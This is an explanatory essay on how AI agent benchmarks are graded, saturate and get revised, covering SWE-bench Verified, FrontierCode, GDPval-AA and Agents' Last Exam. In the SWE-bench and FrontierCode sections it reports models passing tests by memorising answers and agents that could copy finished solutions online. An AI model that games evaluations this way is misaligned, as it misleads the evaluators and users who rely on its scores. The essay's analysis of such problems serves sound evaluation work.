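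When evaluators are testing only a few models, the simplest remedy is a grader from an unrelated family. When they are testing models from every major family, they can take a majority vote of several graders, as the GDPval-AA leaderboard does. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among graders from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across families. A vote also can't catch a fault that every grader misses, such as one in a 3D model that none of them opens properly.

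### Where people are still needed

Automated graders are good enough to rank agents whose work differs clearly in quality, especially when the agents worked under the same conditions and none is related to the grader. They can't establish which of two agents is better when their scores differ by half a point.

Automated graders can also screen work for people. In the example with Opus 4.8, evaluators who checked only the 45 deliverables that the grader accepted would find 16 of the 20 good ones, with less than a fifth of the reviewing. Missing four may be acceptable to a firm that wants usable files. Sending the grader's selection straight to clients would do far more harm, because 29 of the 45 deliverables are bad.

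Criticism from a grader can help an agent improve a draft. When Shi and colleagues turned their grader's findings into instructions for a second attempt, scores rose by 10 points on average, compared with about 4 when the agent got only the original request again. The same grader scored both attempts, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But some repairs were real. One agent had written an application's inner workings and left the screens as placeholders, and after the feedback it built pages and forms that worked in a browser.

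Measuring an absolute acceptance rate requires human reviewers, because an automated grader's error rates can change with the model under test. To avoid grading everything, the reviewers could check all 45 deliverables that the grader accepted from Opus 4.8 and a random sample of the 195 it rejected, then use the sample to estimate how many acceptable ones it wrongly rejected. They would have to repeat this for each new generation of agents, and the rates would be comparable only if the reviewers had stayed equally strict.

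## Why the quality bar is raised as agents improve

The *quality bar* is how good a deliverable must be for a stakeholder to accept it. It depends on the tasks, the criteria, the pass threshold and the comparator (the person whose work the agent has to match). Evaluators can raise the bar by changing any of the four, and they tend to describe these changes in the same words. The table shows what each change would mean for a merger model.

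| Change | Example | What a lower score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | The two companies report in different currencies | The agent struggles with the new job, though it may do the old one as well as ever |
| Stricter or additional criteria | The workbook must also give a source for every assumption | The same file loses marks for something the old rubric ignored |
| A higher threshold | A file needs 90 points instead of 80 | The same file, with the same marks, now fails |
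| A stronger comparator | The agent must match a banker who uses AI, instead of one who doesn't | The same file now loses to a better one |

Evaluators can regrade existing files with a new criterion, threshold or comparator to see how much that change alone lowers the scores. Harder tasks need new files, so separating the effect of the tasks from a change in the agents takes more work.

The human work that agents are compared with can also improve without anyone deciding to raise the bar. If evaluators bought new reference deliverables today, many of the professionals would probably use AI to make them, and an agent would have to match what the professionals and AI produced together. Some evaluators raise the bar deliberately. Epoch AI, for example, no longer asks whether an agent's work would be acceptable from a contractor and instead holds it to the standard of an employee.

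### Why a test stops distinguishing good agents

A test reaches *saturation* when most leading systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. The *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, shows why this happens. In this model, the chance *p* that an agent passes a task depends only on the gap between the agent's ability θ and the task's difficulty *b*:

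*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with a task in place of the opponent. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. When an agent's ability rises by one logit, its odds of passing any task are multiplied by about 2.7.

A pass-or-fail task carries *information* about the agent's ability equal to

*p*(1 − *p*).

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information from all the tasks). The table assumes 100 equally difficult tasks.

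| Pass rate | Information per task | Standard error, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 |

Evaluators would need about 526 tasks at a 95% pass rate to learn as much about an agent's ability as they could from 100 tasks at a 50% pass rate. A one-logit rise in ability takes an agent from passing 50 of 100 tasks to passing about 73, while luck typically moves the count by only 5 or so. The same rise takes an agent from 95 passes to about 98, a difference that luck alone could easily explain.

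Very hard tests measure agents as imprecisely as very easy ones, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the same at 5% as at 95%. When the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, each project provided about 0.024 units of information about that agent. At 41.3%, each provides about 0.24. If all 240 projects were equally hard, the standard error for the leading agent would have fallen from 0.41 logits to 0.13 with no change to the projects. As agents improve, a test can therefore become more useful for a while before it becomes too easy to be useful.

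A task provides more than half of its maximum information when an agent passes it between about 15% and 85% of the time. This is an argument for retiring tasks that the leading agents nearly always pass and holding back those they nearly always fail.

The band has to apply to each task, since an average can hide large differences between tasks. An agent that passes half its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time averages 50%, but the standard error is 0.46.

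Removing tasks that agents can already do makes a test better for ranking them but worse for showing how much of a job they can do. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart from its test because a model could already make one, and the remaining tasks separated strong models better. A manager deciding how much of the team's work to hand over to agents would need a test that includes the chart.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

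In software, a useful test became saturated and was replaced by one with a different standard. The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, took its issues and tests from 12 open-source Python projects, but some of the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner version. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI points out that most of these are simple bugs in well-known projects.

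Developers soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores for nearly every major model. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the slowdown was due to the models or the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8%, they checked for things not mentioned in the request. For example, one original change had fixed three issues with a mathematical function. The benchmark's request describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes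 only that one will fail.

By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, so an agent that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score was already within three points of that. The true maximum may be lower, because OpenAI checked only the problems that were hard for o3, or a little higher, because an agent can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires.

Agents can also pass a faulty test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the version of the software that introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the request and the exact fix. The projects and their fixes are public, and every model OpenAI examined had evidently seen some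 of them in training, so a higher score may only mean that a model has memorised more of the test.

The audit also shows why it is risky to make a test harder by keeping only the tasks that agents fail. This keeps broken tasks as well as difficult ones, and most of the hard problems in OpenAI's sample were broken.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Epoch AI's entry for SWE-bench Verified in a public list of benchmarks now labels it "Flawed" and cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, the software in which it runs the models, and their scores improved significantly, so part of any score on this test reflects the harness.

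### Whether maintainers would merge the changes

A benchmark with harder problems and better tests would still miss whatever the tests don't check. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published two weeks after OpenAI's audit, measured how much that was. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

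The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested more work. They didn't have the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, which helped the agents because nobody had told them to write proper ones.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human changes, without telling them that the projects had already merged these. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR treated this as the score of work that is good enough in practice and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

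On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR counted any change that failed the tests as a rejection. That is probably a little harsh, given what OpenAI found, but in a small check the maintainers would have accepted such a change on only 1 of 27 issues.

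The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the results can't show whether the strict standards were the project's or the reviewer's. METR also found that the acceptance rate had risen more slowly than the test scores, but this finding is weak because it largely disappears when the comparison includes only the models that were the best of their time.

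The rejected human changes are harder to interpret. If they reflect chance differences between reviewers, then even a perfect change would be accepted only about 68% of the time, and METR's adjustment is fair. But the projects' standards may also have risen since they merged the work, in which case dividing the agents' acceptance rate by 68% would give them credit for meeting an older, lower standard. If two maintainers reviewed each human change independently, consistent rejections would suggest that the standard had changed. With only 47 changes, the 68% could also be off by about 13 points either way.

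The agents had only one try, so METR doesn't conclude that they couldn't write acceptable code. It suggests that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

The study also shows that a test can miss further improvement once agents can pass it. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of changes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63. Most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Evaluators and developers who compared the two models by the tests alone would have seen almost no progress.

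### FrontierCode's merge criteria

In June 2026, Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a test built around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they can write good code. Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), by a contributor to the project, cites METR's study as background. The test's name refers to FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which leading models scored below 2% when it came out.

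More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project's code and guidelines, as a new contributor would.

Maintainers sort their criteria into *blockers*, which a change must meet to be merged, and non-blockers such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, no matter how many other criteria it meets. Any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

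Blockers can concern more than whether the code works. In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same message either way, but if the maintainers later change the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. This solution fails the maintainers' criteria.

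The graders use ordinary tests where they can. They check the agent's own tests by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't have detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change. A correct solution might use a different function name from the one the tests expect, so a language model adapts the tests to the solution. This avoids the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A language model also judges qualities such as readability.

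Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, so their graders accept far fewer wrong solutions. Elsewhere they make a different claim, describing the 81% as a reduction in misclassification errors compared with other leading benchmarks, which would also include correct solutions that the graders reject. How much an 81% reduction matters also depends on the starting rate. It would lower a rate of 20% to about 4%, but a rate of 5% to about 1%.

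The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks in three nested subsets. Diamond was the 50 hardest, Main was the 100 hardest, and Extended was the full set. Opus 4.8 led on Diamond with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. A FrontierCode score means little without its subset and version, because the subsets differ in difficulty and the versions differ in what they require.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that reports results only for Main and Extended and scores any run that uses the internet unfairly as zero. The tasks come from public projects, so an agent might find the finished solution online. Agents are still allowed to look up documentation, as any programmer would.

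By September, several models had similar scores on this version. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models with scores between 42.0% and 53.3% on Main. The company's own SWE-2 scored 50.0%, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1. With 100 tasks, a different selection could easily reverse a gap that small. The models were still far from 100%, so the test was not saturated.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has harder tasks and more criteria than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, in programs that are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more projects and now include security fixes and work on speed. The tasks also have 43% more blockers.

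Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the request and the code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the bug described has followed its instructions, but the user's program is still broken. Cognition tests for thoroughness because users increasingly want agents to work without a person correcting them along the way.

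Because an agent must meet every blocker to pass, adding blockers lowers the pass rate even if each one is easy. If an agent meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of passing falls from about 70% with seven blockers to 60% with ten, although its code is no worse. Cognition made the tasks larger at the same time, so the results can't show how much of the new difficulty comes from the criteria.

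The new version separates the models better. The eight models that Cognition lists on both versions span about 11 points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0. The order also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third place to sixth. The three models that overtook it had been within three points of it on version 1.1, so the older ranking may have been imprecise. Or the new criteria may test a skill, such as thoroughness, that the old ones mostly left out.

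### When clients come to expect more

Evaluators need a harder test when agents get similar scores, but that doesn't explain why a client would want better work than before. A theory from product design offers a possible reason. In the 1980s, the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues sorted product features by how customers react when each one is present and when it is missing.

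*Attractive* features please people who have them, but nobody complains if they are missing. *One-dimensional* features, such as a car's fuel economy, please people when present and annoy them when absent. People take *must-be* features for granted, so they notice them only when something is wrong. Researchers find out which kind a feature is by asking customers how they would feel if the product had it and how they would feel if it didn't.

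In Kano's account, features tend to move from attractive to must-be as they become common. A remote control was once a reason to buy a particular television, and now a buyer would return a television that came without one.

Office work could follow the same path. Suppose an agent delivers a merger model with a note listing errors it found in the client's data. The first client to receive such a note may be delighted. Once every agent supplies one, clients may come to rely on it and see a model without one as careless work. A rubric could raise the bar to match without adding any criteria, by changing the note from a nice-to-have criterion worth 1 point to a critical one worth 10, or in FrontierCode's terms, from a non-blocker to a blocker.

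There is only weak evidence from 2025 and 2026 that clients have begun to expect more. Lu and colleagues call correctness "table stakes", and Cognition later described growing demand for autonomy. Both reports come from a company that sells a coding agent, and neither measures how the same clients' expectations changed. METR mentions, as a possible limit on its results, that open-source standards may shift as agents write and review more code. The maintainers in its study rejected old changes written by humans, which could equally reflect a higher standard or inconsistent reviewing.

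Asking the same clients Kano's two questions every year would give better evidence. If more of them said they expected a feature and would dislike its absence, the standard would have risen. But Kano's theory predicts what people will take for granted at a given price, and agents are also changing the price, so clients could become more tolerant. A manager who gets a usable draft in ten minutes for a few dollars may not mind fixing its layout, and might accept work from an agent that they would have sent back to an expensive consultant.

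### The objection that this moves the goalposts

Critics can fairly complain that evaluators keep changing the standard after agents meet it. Once agents passed the tests, evaluators asked for code that a maintainer would merge, and when scores on that bunched together, they added more merge blockers. If every success leads to a harder test, agents will always seem to be failing, however useful they become. Benchmark developers also benefit from low scores, because a test that models still do poorly on looks more valuable than one they have nearly mastered.

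The objection is right that a new test can't undo an old result. If an agent fixed a bug in 2025 without having memorised the answer, it fixed the bug, whatever the code looked like. Anyone who predicted that agents would never manage this was wrong, and criticising the code's style doesn't change that.

A stronger comparator sets a new standard, but some of these changes measure an existing standard more accurately. Maintainers were rejecting badly written code long before agents existed, and SWE-bench's tests never measured code quality. People who took a score of 60% to mean that an agent could deal with 60% of a project's issues were assuming that its code met the maintainers' standard, which nobody had checked. Adding the maintainers' criteria corrects that mistake.

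An evaluator can check a revised standard by grading competent professionals' ordinary work against it. If that work passes, the evaluator is probably asking agents for what stakeholders already expected. Otherwise, the evaluator is asking agents for more than stakeholders have been accepting from people.

| Change | Effect on the standard | Do professionals still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing faulty problems from SWE-bench | Same standard, measured with fewer errors | Yes, the original human changes pass the tests |
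| Asking maintainers instead of relying on tests | An old standard, measured more fully | Mostly, with 68% of the human changes accepted |
| Giving zero for looking up a solution in FrontierCode 1.1 | Same standard, with a loophole closed | Yes, since the original programmers had no finished solution to copy |
| Adding blockers in FrontierCode 2.0 | Possibly a higher standard | Uncertain |
| Comparing agents with professionals who use AI | A new standard | Those who work without AI may not |

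METR's result also shows that professional work doesn't need to pass every time. If maintainers accept 68% of the work their projects have already merged, an agent with a 68% acceptance rate has reached the human level on that test, and a target of 100% would be unreasonable.

FrontierCode 2.0 is the difficult case. Its criteria come from maintainers, and the examples of thoroughness sound like things a good programmer would do anyway, but some of the changes that projects originally merged might fail those criteria. The reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. This doesn't prove that the merged changes would fail, because the maintainers may have combined several changes into one task or reworded the request. Cognition also says that its reviews often found subtle problems in the original code, including a security flaw that it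 reported to the project.

A criterion can be fair even if a professional's work fails it. The maintainers of the project with the security flaw would presumably have refused to merge the code if they had noticed the flaw, so rejecting an agent's code for the same flaw holds the agent to the standard they meant to apply. If the maintainers would knowingly merge a change despite a fault, the criterion for that fault does not belong among the blockers.

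FrontierCode has some safeguards against unreasonable criteria. For the first version, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly rejected it. Cognition's researchers also solved a random selection of the tasks. These checks show that a skilled person can pass, but the task authors, unlike a typical contributor, knew the criteria.

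A stronger check would be to give the tasks to experienced contributors who had never seen the criteria, with the same request the agents received and one attempt each. If most of them passed, a low score for an agent would show that it falls short of ordinary professional work. If most of them failed, the test could still rank agents, but calling its standard the one for merging code would be misleading. A much cheaper check would be to run the original merged changes through the same graders, after adjusting for any differences in the request.

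A new standard can also be the right one. A client who can hire a banker with AI tools has little reason to care whether an agent working alone beats a banker without them. But an agent's loss to a banker with AI tools isn't evidence that agents are still behind the bankers of 2024.

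## Changing the standard while keeping scores comparable

After evaluators raise their standards, new scores reflect both the agents' performance and the higher standards. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. In September, it gave the same model 51. The score fell because the company had dropped a science test that the leading models had mastered, added two demanding tests of office work, and replaced its tests of coding and business software.

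A fall of 12 points at least makes readers suspicious. A small rise is easier to misread because it looks like ordinary progress.

### Grading old work under the new standard

The most direct remedy is to regrade old deliverables. Suppose evaluators give agents the same tasks in January and June, and in between they drop some rubric lines about layout that had caused acceptable work to fail. January's agents scored 52 under the old rubric, and June's agents score 60 under the new one. The evaluators then regrade January's files under the new rubric, and the score is 57.

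| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| January's files | 52 | 57 |
| June's files | not graded | 60 |

January's files didn't change, so the 5 points between 52 and 57 come from the standard. The other 3 come from the agents.

The evaluators could also fill the empty cell by grading June's files under the old rubric. If those files score 56, the agents improved by 4 points on the old standard and by 3 on the new one. Both figures are right, because the size of an improvement depends on what the rubric rewards. A large difference between the two figures could show which qualities improved. For example, if June's files scored 52 under the old rubric, which would be no improvement, all of the agents' progress would be in qualities that the old rubric ignored.

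The 5-point difference is also more certain than the 3-point difference. Both of January's scores come from the same files, so luck in the agents' work cancels out. The 3-point difference is between scores for different files. On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, it would amount to three tasks, which an agent could gain or lose by chance.

Regrading only works if the evaluators kept the files and can still open them. Human graders should also mark January's and June's files together, without knowing the dates, or a change in their strictness will look like an effect of the rubric. Regrading three attempts at each of 100 tasks with an automated grader would cost $150 at the 50 cents per set of files that Lau and colleagues paid.

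Artificial Analysis has regraded old work several times. Its SciCode test of scientific programming used to stop any program still running after 60 seconds and count it as a failure. Some of those programs were correct but slow, so the company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In November it regraded every model on CritPt, a physics test, after the test's developers made the grading more robust.

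Replacing an automated grader requires the same check. In August, Artificial Analysis switched three tests to a newer grading model and updated a fourth test's tasks and grader. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a 2.7-point rise for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The company recalculated all its published scores, so no table mixed the old and new graders' marks.

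Regrading can't help when the tasks are new, because the old agents never attempted them. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, has improved tasks, a panel of three AI judges, and a new rule that gives zero to any deliverable with a serious invented claim. Its main score also changed, from the share of criteria passed to a measure that requires passing every criterion. Artificial Analysis warns that the two versions aren't comparable. Evaluators could apply the new rule to old files, but they would have to run an old agent again to see how it does on the revised tasks, which is possible only while its developer still offers the model.

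### Linking two versions through shared tasks

Exam boards have a similar problem, because last year's students won't sit this year's paper. One solution is to put some of the same questions in both papers. The board can then use scores on the shared questions to compare the two groups of students, and work out whether the rest of the new paper is harder.

The same method works for agents. Suppose two versions of a test have 100 tasks each and share 40 of them.

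| | 40 shared tasks | 60 tasks in the old version only | 60 tasks in the new version only | Score on its own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January's agent | 60% | 60% | not attempted | 60 |
| June's agent | 70% | not attempted | 45% | 55 |

The headline score fell from 60 to 55, but June's agent did better on the tasks that both agents attempted. The Rasch model expresses this advantage as a difference in ability, measured in log odds, or logits. A pass rate of 60% corresponds to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 logits and 70% to about 0.85, so June's agent is ahead by 0.44 logits.

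June's agent passed 45% of the 60 new tasks, which is log odds of −0.20. Subtracting 0.44 gives −0.64, or a pass rate of about 34%. January's agent would therefore have passed about 21 of the new tasks along with its 24 shared ones, for a score of about 45 on the new version. June's agent scored 55 on that version, so the apparent fall of 5 points was a gain of about 10.

This calculation treats the tasks in each group as equally difficult, whereas a real analysis would estimate each task's difficulty separately. It also depends heavily on the shared tasks, of which June's agent passed 28 and January's passed 24. If June's agent had seen the answers to four of them in training, it might have no real advantage. Even without a leak, a difference of four tasks out of 40 could be luck, so evaluators need many shared tasks or several attempts at each.

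The shared tasks must also still measure the same thing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has different time and computing limits from version 2.1, along with clearer instructions and better checks. A task carried over between versions that differ in these ways might become easier even if its wording stays the same. A GDPval task might also become easier once its assumed date has passed.

Evaluators can check whether any shared task has unexpectedly become easier or harder relative to the others. If most tasks keep their order of difficulty but one of the hardest becomes one of the easiest, its answer may have leaked. But agents can also gain a skill suddenly. For example, an agent that learns to use design software may start passing every design task at once. Reading the agent's working helps to distinguish a leak from a new skill, as it did when OpenAI found GPT-5.2 relying on details that weren't in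 the request.

### How removing mastered tasks hides progress

Suppose an agent scores 100, 70, 65, 60 and 65 on five tasks, an average of 72. The evaluators then drop the first task because it no longer separates the leading agents. The agent's average on the other four is 65, so its reported score falls by 7 points even though its work hasn't changed.

If the evaluators repeat this every six months, the average could stay between 65 and 72 for years while agents take over one task after another. Someone watching the published score would see no progress, although the team using the agents would have less and less to do by hand.

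The 65% that Hong and colleagues report for the leading models is an average of this kind, since it leaves out Epoch AI's basic chart task. They disclose the omission, so readers can take it into account.

Artificial Analysis handles the problem better with CritPt. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems on all five attempts, so the company's index counts only the other 40. A model that solves the 30 easy problems and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the remaining 40. The company still runs all 70 problems and publishes the full-set score separately.

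Dropping easy problems also makes gaps between models look bigger. If one model solves four more problems than another, its score is 5.7 points higher on the full set and 10 points higher on the harder one.

Another option is to list retired tasks beside the current score. For the five-task example, the entry would be "one task retired at 100, average of 65 on the other four". Occasionally rerunning the retired tasks would show whether a new model had become worse at them.

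### GDPval-AA's versions in 2026

GDPval-AA shows how hard it is to follow one score through a year of changes. Artificial Analysis has agents attempt the 220 public GDPval tasks, uses AI judges to compare their deliverables in pairs, and summarises the results as Elo ratings. The company's version history and announcements give this sequence of changes for 2026.

| Date | What changed | Effect on ratings |
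|---|---|---|
| January | Launch with one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which Gemini 3.1 Pro later replaced | Small changes later, such as GPT-5.5 going from 1777 in April to 1769 in June |
| June (version 2) | A panel of three judges, human work set at 1000, 250 turns instead of 100, more software | Leading models fell by about 245 points |
| Early September | Better sampling of comparisons and a re-anchored scale | Steadier ratings as new models join, according to the company |
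| Later in September | Newer models on the panel of judges | Size not stated |
| September to October (version 2.1) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1600, and a new statistical model | Ratings shifted, with the order "largely preserved" |
| October | GDPval-AA left the Intelligence Index but continued as a separate test | None |

The change in June had the largest documented effect. On the old scale, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated them at 1638 and 1531. The gap shrank only from 121 points to 107, so Opus 4.8's expected score against GPT-5.5 fell from about 67% to 65%. Most of the drop in both ratings came from moving the scale.

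The other 14 points could come from the new judges, the longer time limit, the extra software or chance. Artificial Analysis made all three changes at once. To separate their effects, it could have had the new panel judge the old files before running the agents again with 250 turns.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had already criticised the first version. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), he praised Artificial Analysis for its openness but said that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing". He wanted the company to stop reporting the result.

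An AI judge can provide some information, especially over many comparisons. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. But a single judge's biases affect every rating, and a developer can train a model on public tasks.

The panel in version 2 dealt with the first of these problems. Its three judges come from different companies, and Artificial Analysis draws one to decide each comparison rather than having all three vote. A judge that favours its own model family therefore influences only about a third of the results.

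Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick again objected to the AI judges and public questions in version 2, and found it unclear how the company had set the human rating.

The numbers support his doubt about the human rating. Opus 4.8 is rated 1638, which is 638 points above the human rating of 1000 and implies an expected score of about 97.5% against a professional. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result on GDPval itself, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives 67%, or a lead of only about 120 points. Opus 4.8 is newer, but it is hard to believe it is 500 points better. AI judges may rate AI-written files higher than human experts do, or small errors may have built up over a long chain of comparisons between models.

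A rating of 1000 was therefore a useful fixed point for the scale, but it was misleading as a measure of how well professionals perform. Readers could take Opus 4.8's rating of 1638 to mean that it nearly always beats a professional, although human graders had found no model that came close to doing so.

Elo ratings can also change when the rules stay the same, because each rating depends on the other models in the comparisons. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a third-party reference page, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1818 in June and about 1756 in July. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had improved its sampling and re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable as new models join. It had already been freezing each model's rating for use in the Intelligence Index. Freezing keeps old index scores from changing, but two frozen ratings may be based on comparisons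 with different sets of models.

Version 2.1 changed more than the anchor. It uses Crowd-BT, a statistical model that allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong winner. In its usual form, if *p* is the true chance that A's work is better and a judge reports the better work correctly with probability *q*, A's share of the reported wins is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

Suppose A wins 75% of the reported comparisons. If the judge is always right, *p* is 75% and A leads by 191 Elo points. If the judge is right 90% of the time, *p* is about 81% and the lead is 255 points. Because the same decisions can produce different gaps between ratings, adding a constant to a version 2 rating won't turn it into a version 2.1 rating. Artificial Analysis would have to recalculate the old ratings from the stored comparisons.

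The new anchor also needs to be an exact version of a model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists an October release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1746, compared with 1600 for the original. If Artificial Analysis had replaced the original with the update as the anchor at 1600, every other rating would have fallen by about 146 points.

An order that is "largely preserved" is reassuring for models far apart in the ranking, but not for models with similar ratings. In late November, Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro had ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so a different panel could easily put them in another order.

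Artificial Analysis cut GDPval-AA's weight in its index from 20% in June to 10% in September and to zero in October. Meanwhile, the share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 20% to 40%, then to 45%. The company says this makes the tests harder to game. These changes address part of Mollick's criticism of the index, but not his criticism of GDPval-AA, which still uses AI judges and public tasks.

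### Evaluations that renew their tasks

Some evaluations replace their tasks regularly, so that a leaked task stops counting before it does much harm. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to be updated in this way. The test covers 55 fields of work done on computers, from finance to manufacturing design. More than 250 professionals helped build it, contributing projects they had already completed. Most tasks require an agent to use both desktop programs and typed commands. The agent's files are checked automatically against the professional's own output or a rubric.

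Sun and colleagues published 150 of the collection's 1,490 tasks and kept 1,017 private. The other 323 were still awaiting checks. From time to time, private tasks will move into the public set to replace retired ones. Developers can study the public tasks to see what the test involves, while most of the scoring material stays hidden.

Sun and colleagues checked that the public tasks are representative of the whole collection, so an agent's public score should be close to its private score, at least until developers start training on the public tasks. After that, a gap between the two can be a sign that the public score is inflated. Suppose an agent passes 26% of both sets, and its successor passes 40% of the public tasks but 30% of the private ones. The private result suggests a gain of 4 percentage points, and the other 10 points on the public tasks probably come from familiarity with them.

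Evaluators can compare results from before and after a rotation by using the tasks that stayed private. If 150 private tasks became public, 867 would remain, and agents tested before and after the change would all have been tested on them. A pass rate on that many tasks is accurate to within about 3 points. The tasks that became public are a poor basis for comparison because developers can now see them.

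In their test, Sun and colleagues distinguish a workflow, such as turning a drawing into a 3D model, from a task instance, which is one set of input files with its expected output. Instances of the same workflow share grading code. If an instance leaks, evaluators could replace it with another from the same workflow, which should measure nearly the same skill. They would still need to run some agents on both to compare their difficulty, since one drawing may be much harder than another.

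The collection is also meant to grow as new industries join, which can change the average even if no task leaks. For example, if an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks and then fails all 10 tasks added by a new industry, its score falls from 30% to about 27%. Publishing a score on a fixed core of tasks beside the overall score would prevent confusion.

Published figures for the test are already hard to compare. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tasks across the systems tested, while Sun and colleagues give an average below 1%. The figures might cover different sets of agents or different versions of the hardest tier. Adding several weak agents would lower the average even if the best agent's score stayed the same, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents got worse.

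### What a version note should state

Artificial Analysis's note from August is a good example to follow. It named the tests and graders that had changed, gave the typical and largest effects on scores, and confirmed that all published results used the new version. It would have been even better if it had separated the effects of the new graders and the revised banking test. The note on GDPval-AA version 2.1 explains the new anchor and statistical model but says only that ratings shift, so a reader with a rating from the summer can't tell what it would be now.

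A note should also explain the timing of a change. Artificial Analysis held back updates during several major launches to keep its index stable, then brought some forward in September because models were improving quickly. Under version 4.2 of the index, GPT-6 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within days, and the two tied at 53. The company says each change "stands on its own merits", and harder tests were a reasonable response to saturation. But evaluators who choose when to revise a test after seeing the results can favour a model without meaning to. They can reduce that risk by announcing the date and the changes in advance and publishing scores under both versions for a while.

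For the revised rubric in the January and June example, a useful note could be short.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The change | Dropped 12 criteria about layout, with the same tasks, threshold, grader and agent software |
| The reason and date | The criteria had failed files that professionals accepted, and the evaluators decided to drop them in April, before June's results |
| The effect on the same files | January's average rises from 52 to 57 |
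| The effect on individual agents | Largest change 9 points, with second and third place swapped |
| Tasks removed or added | None (otherwise, the scores with and without them) |
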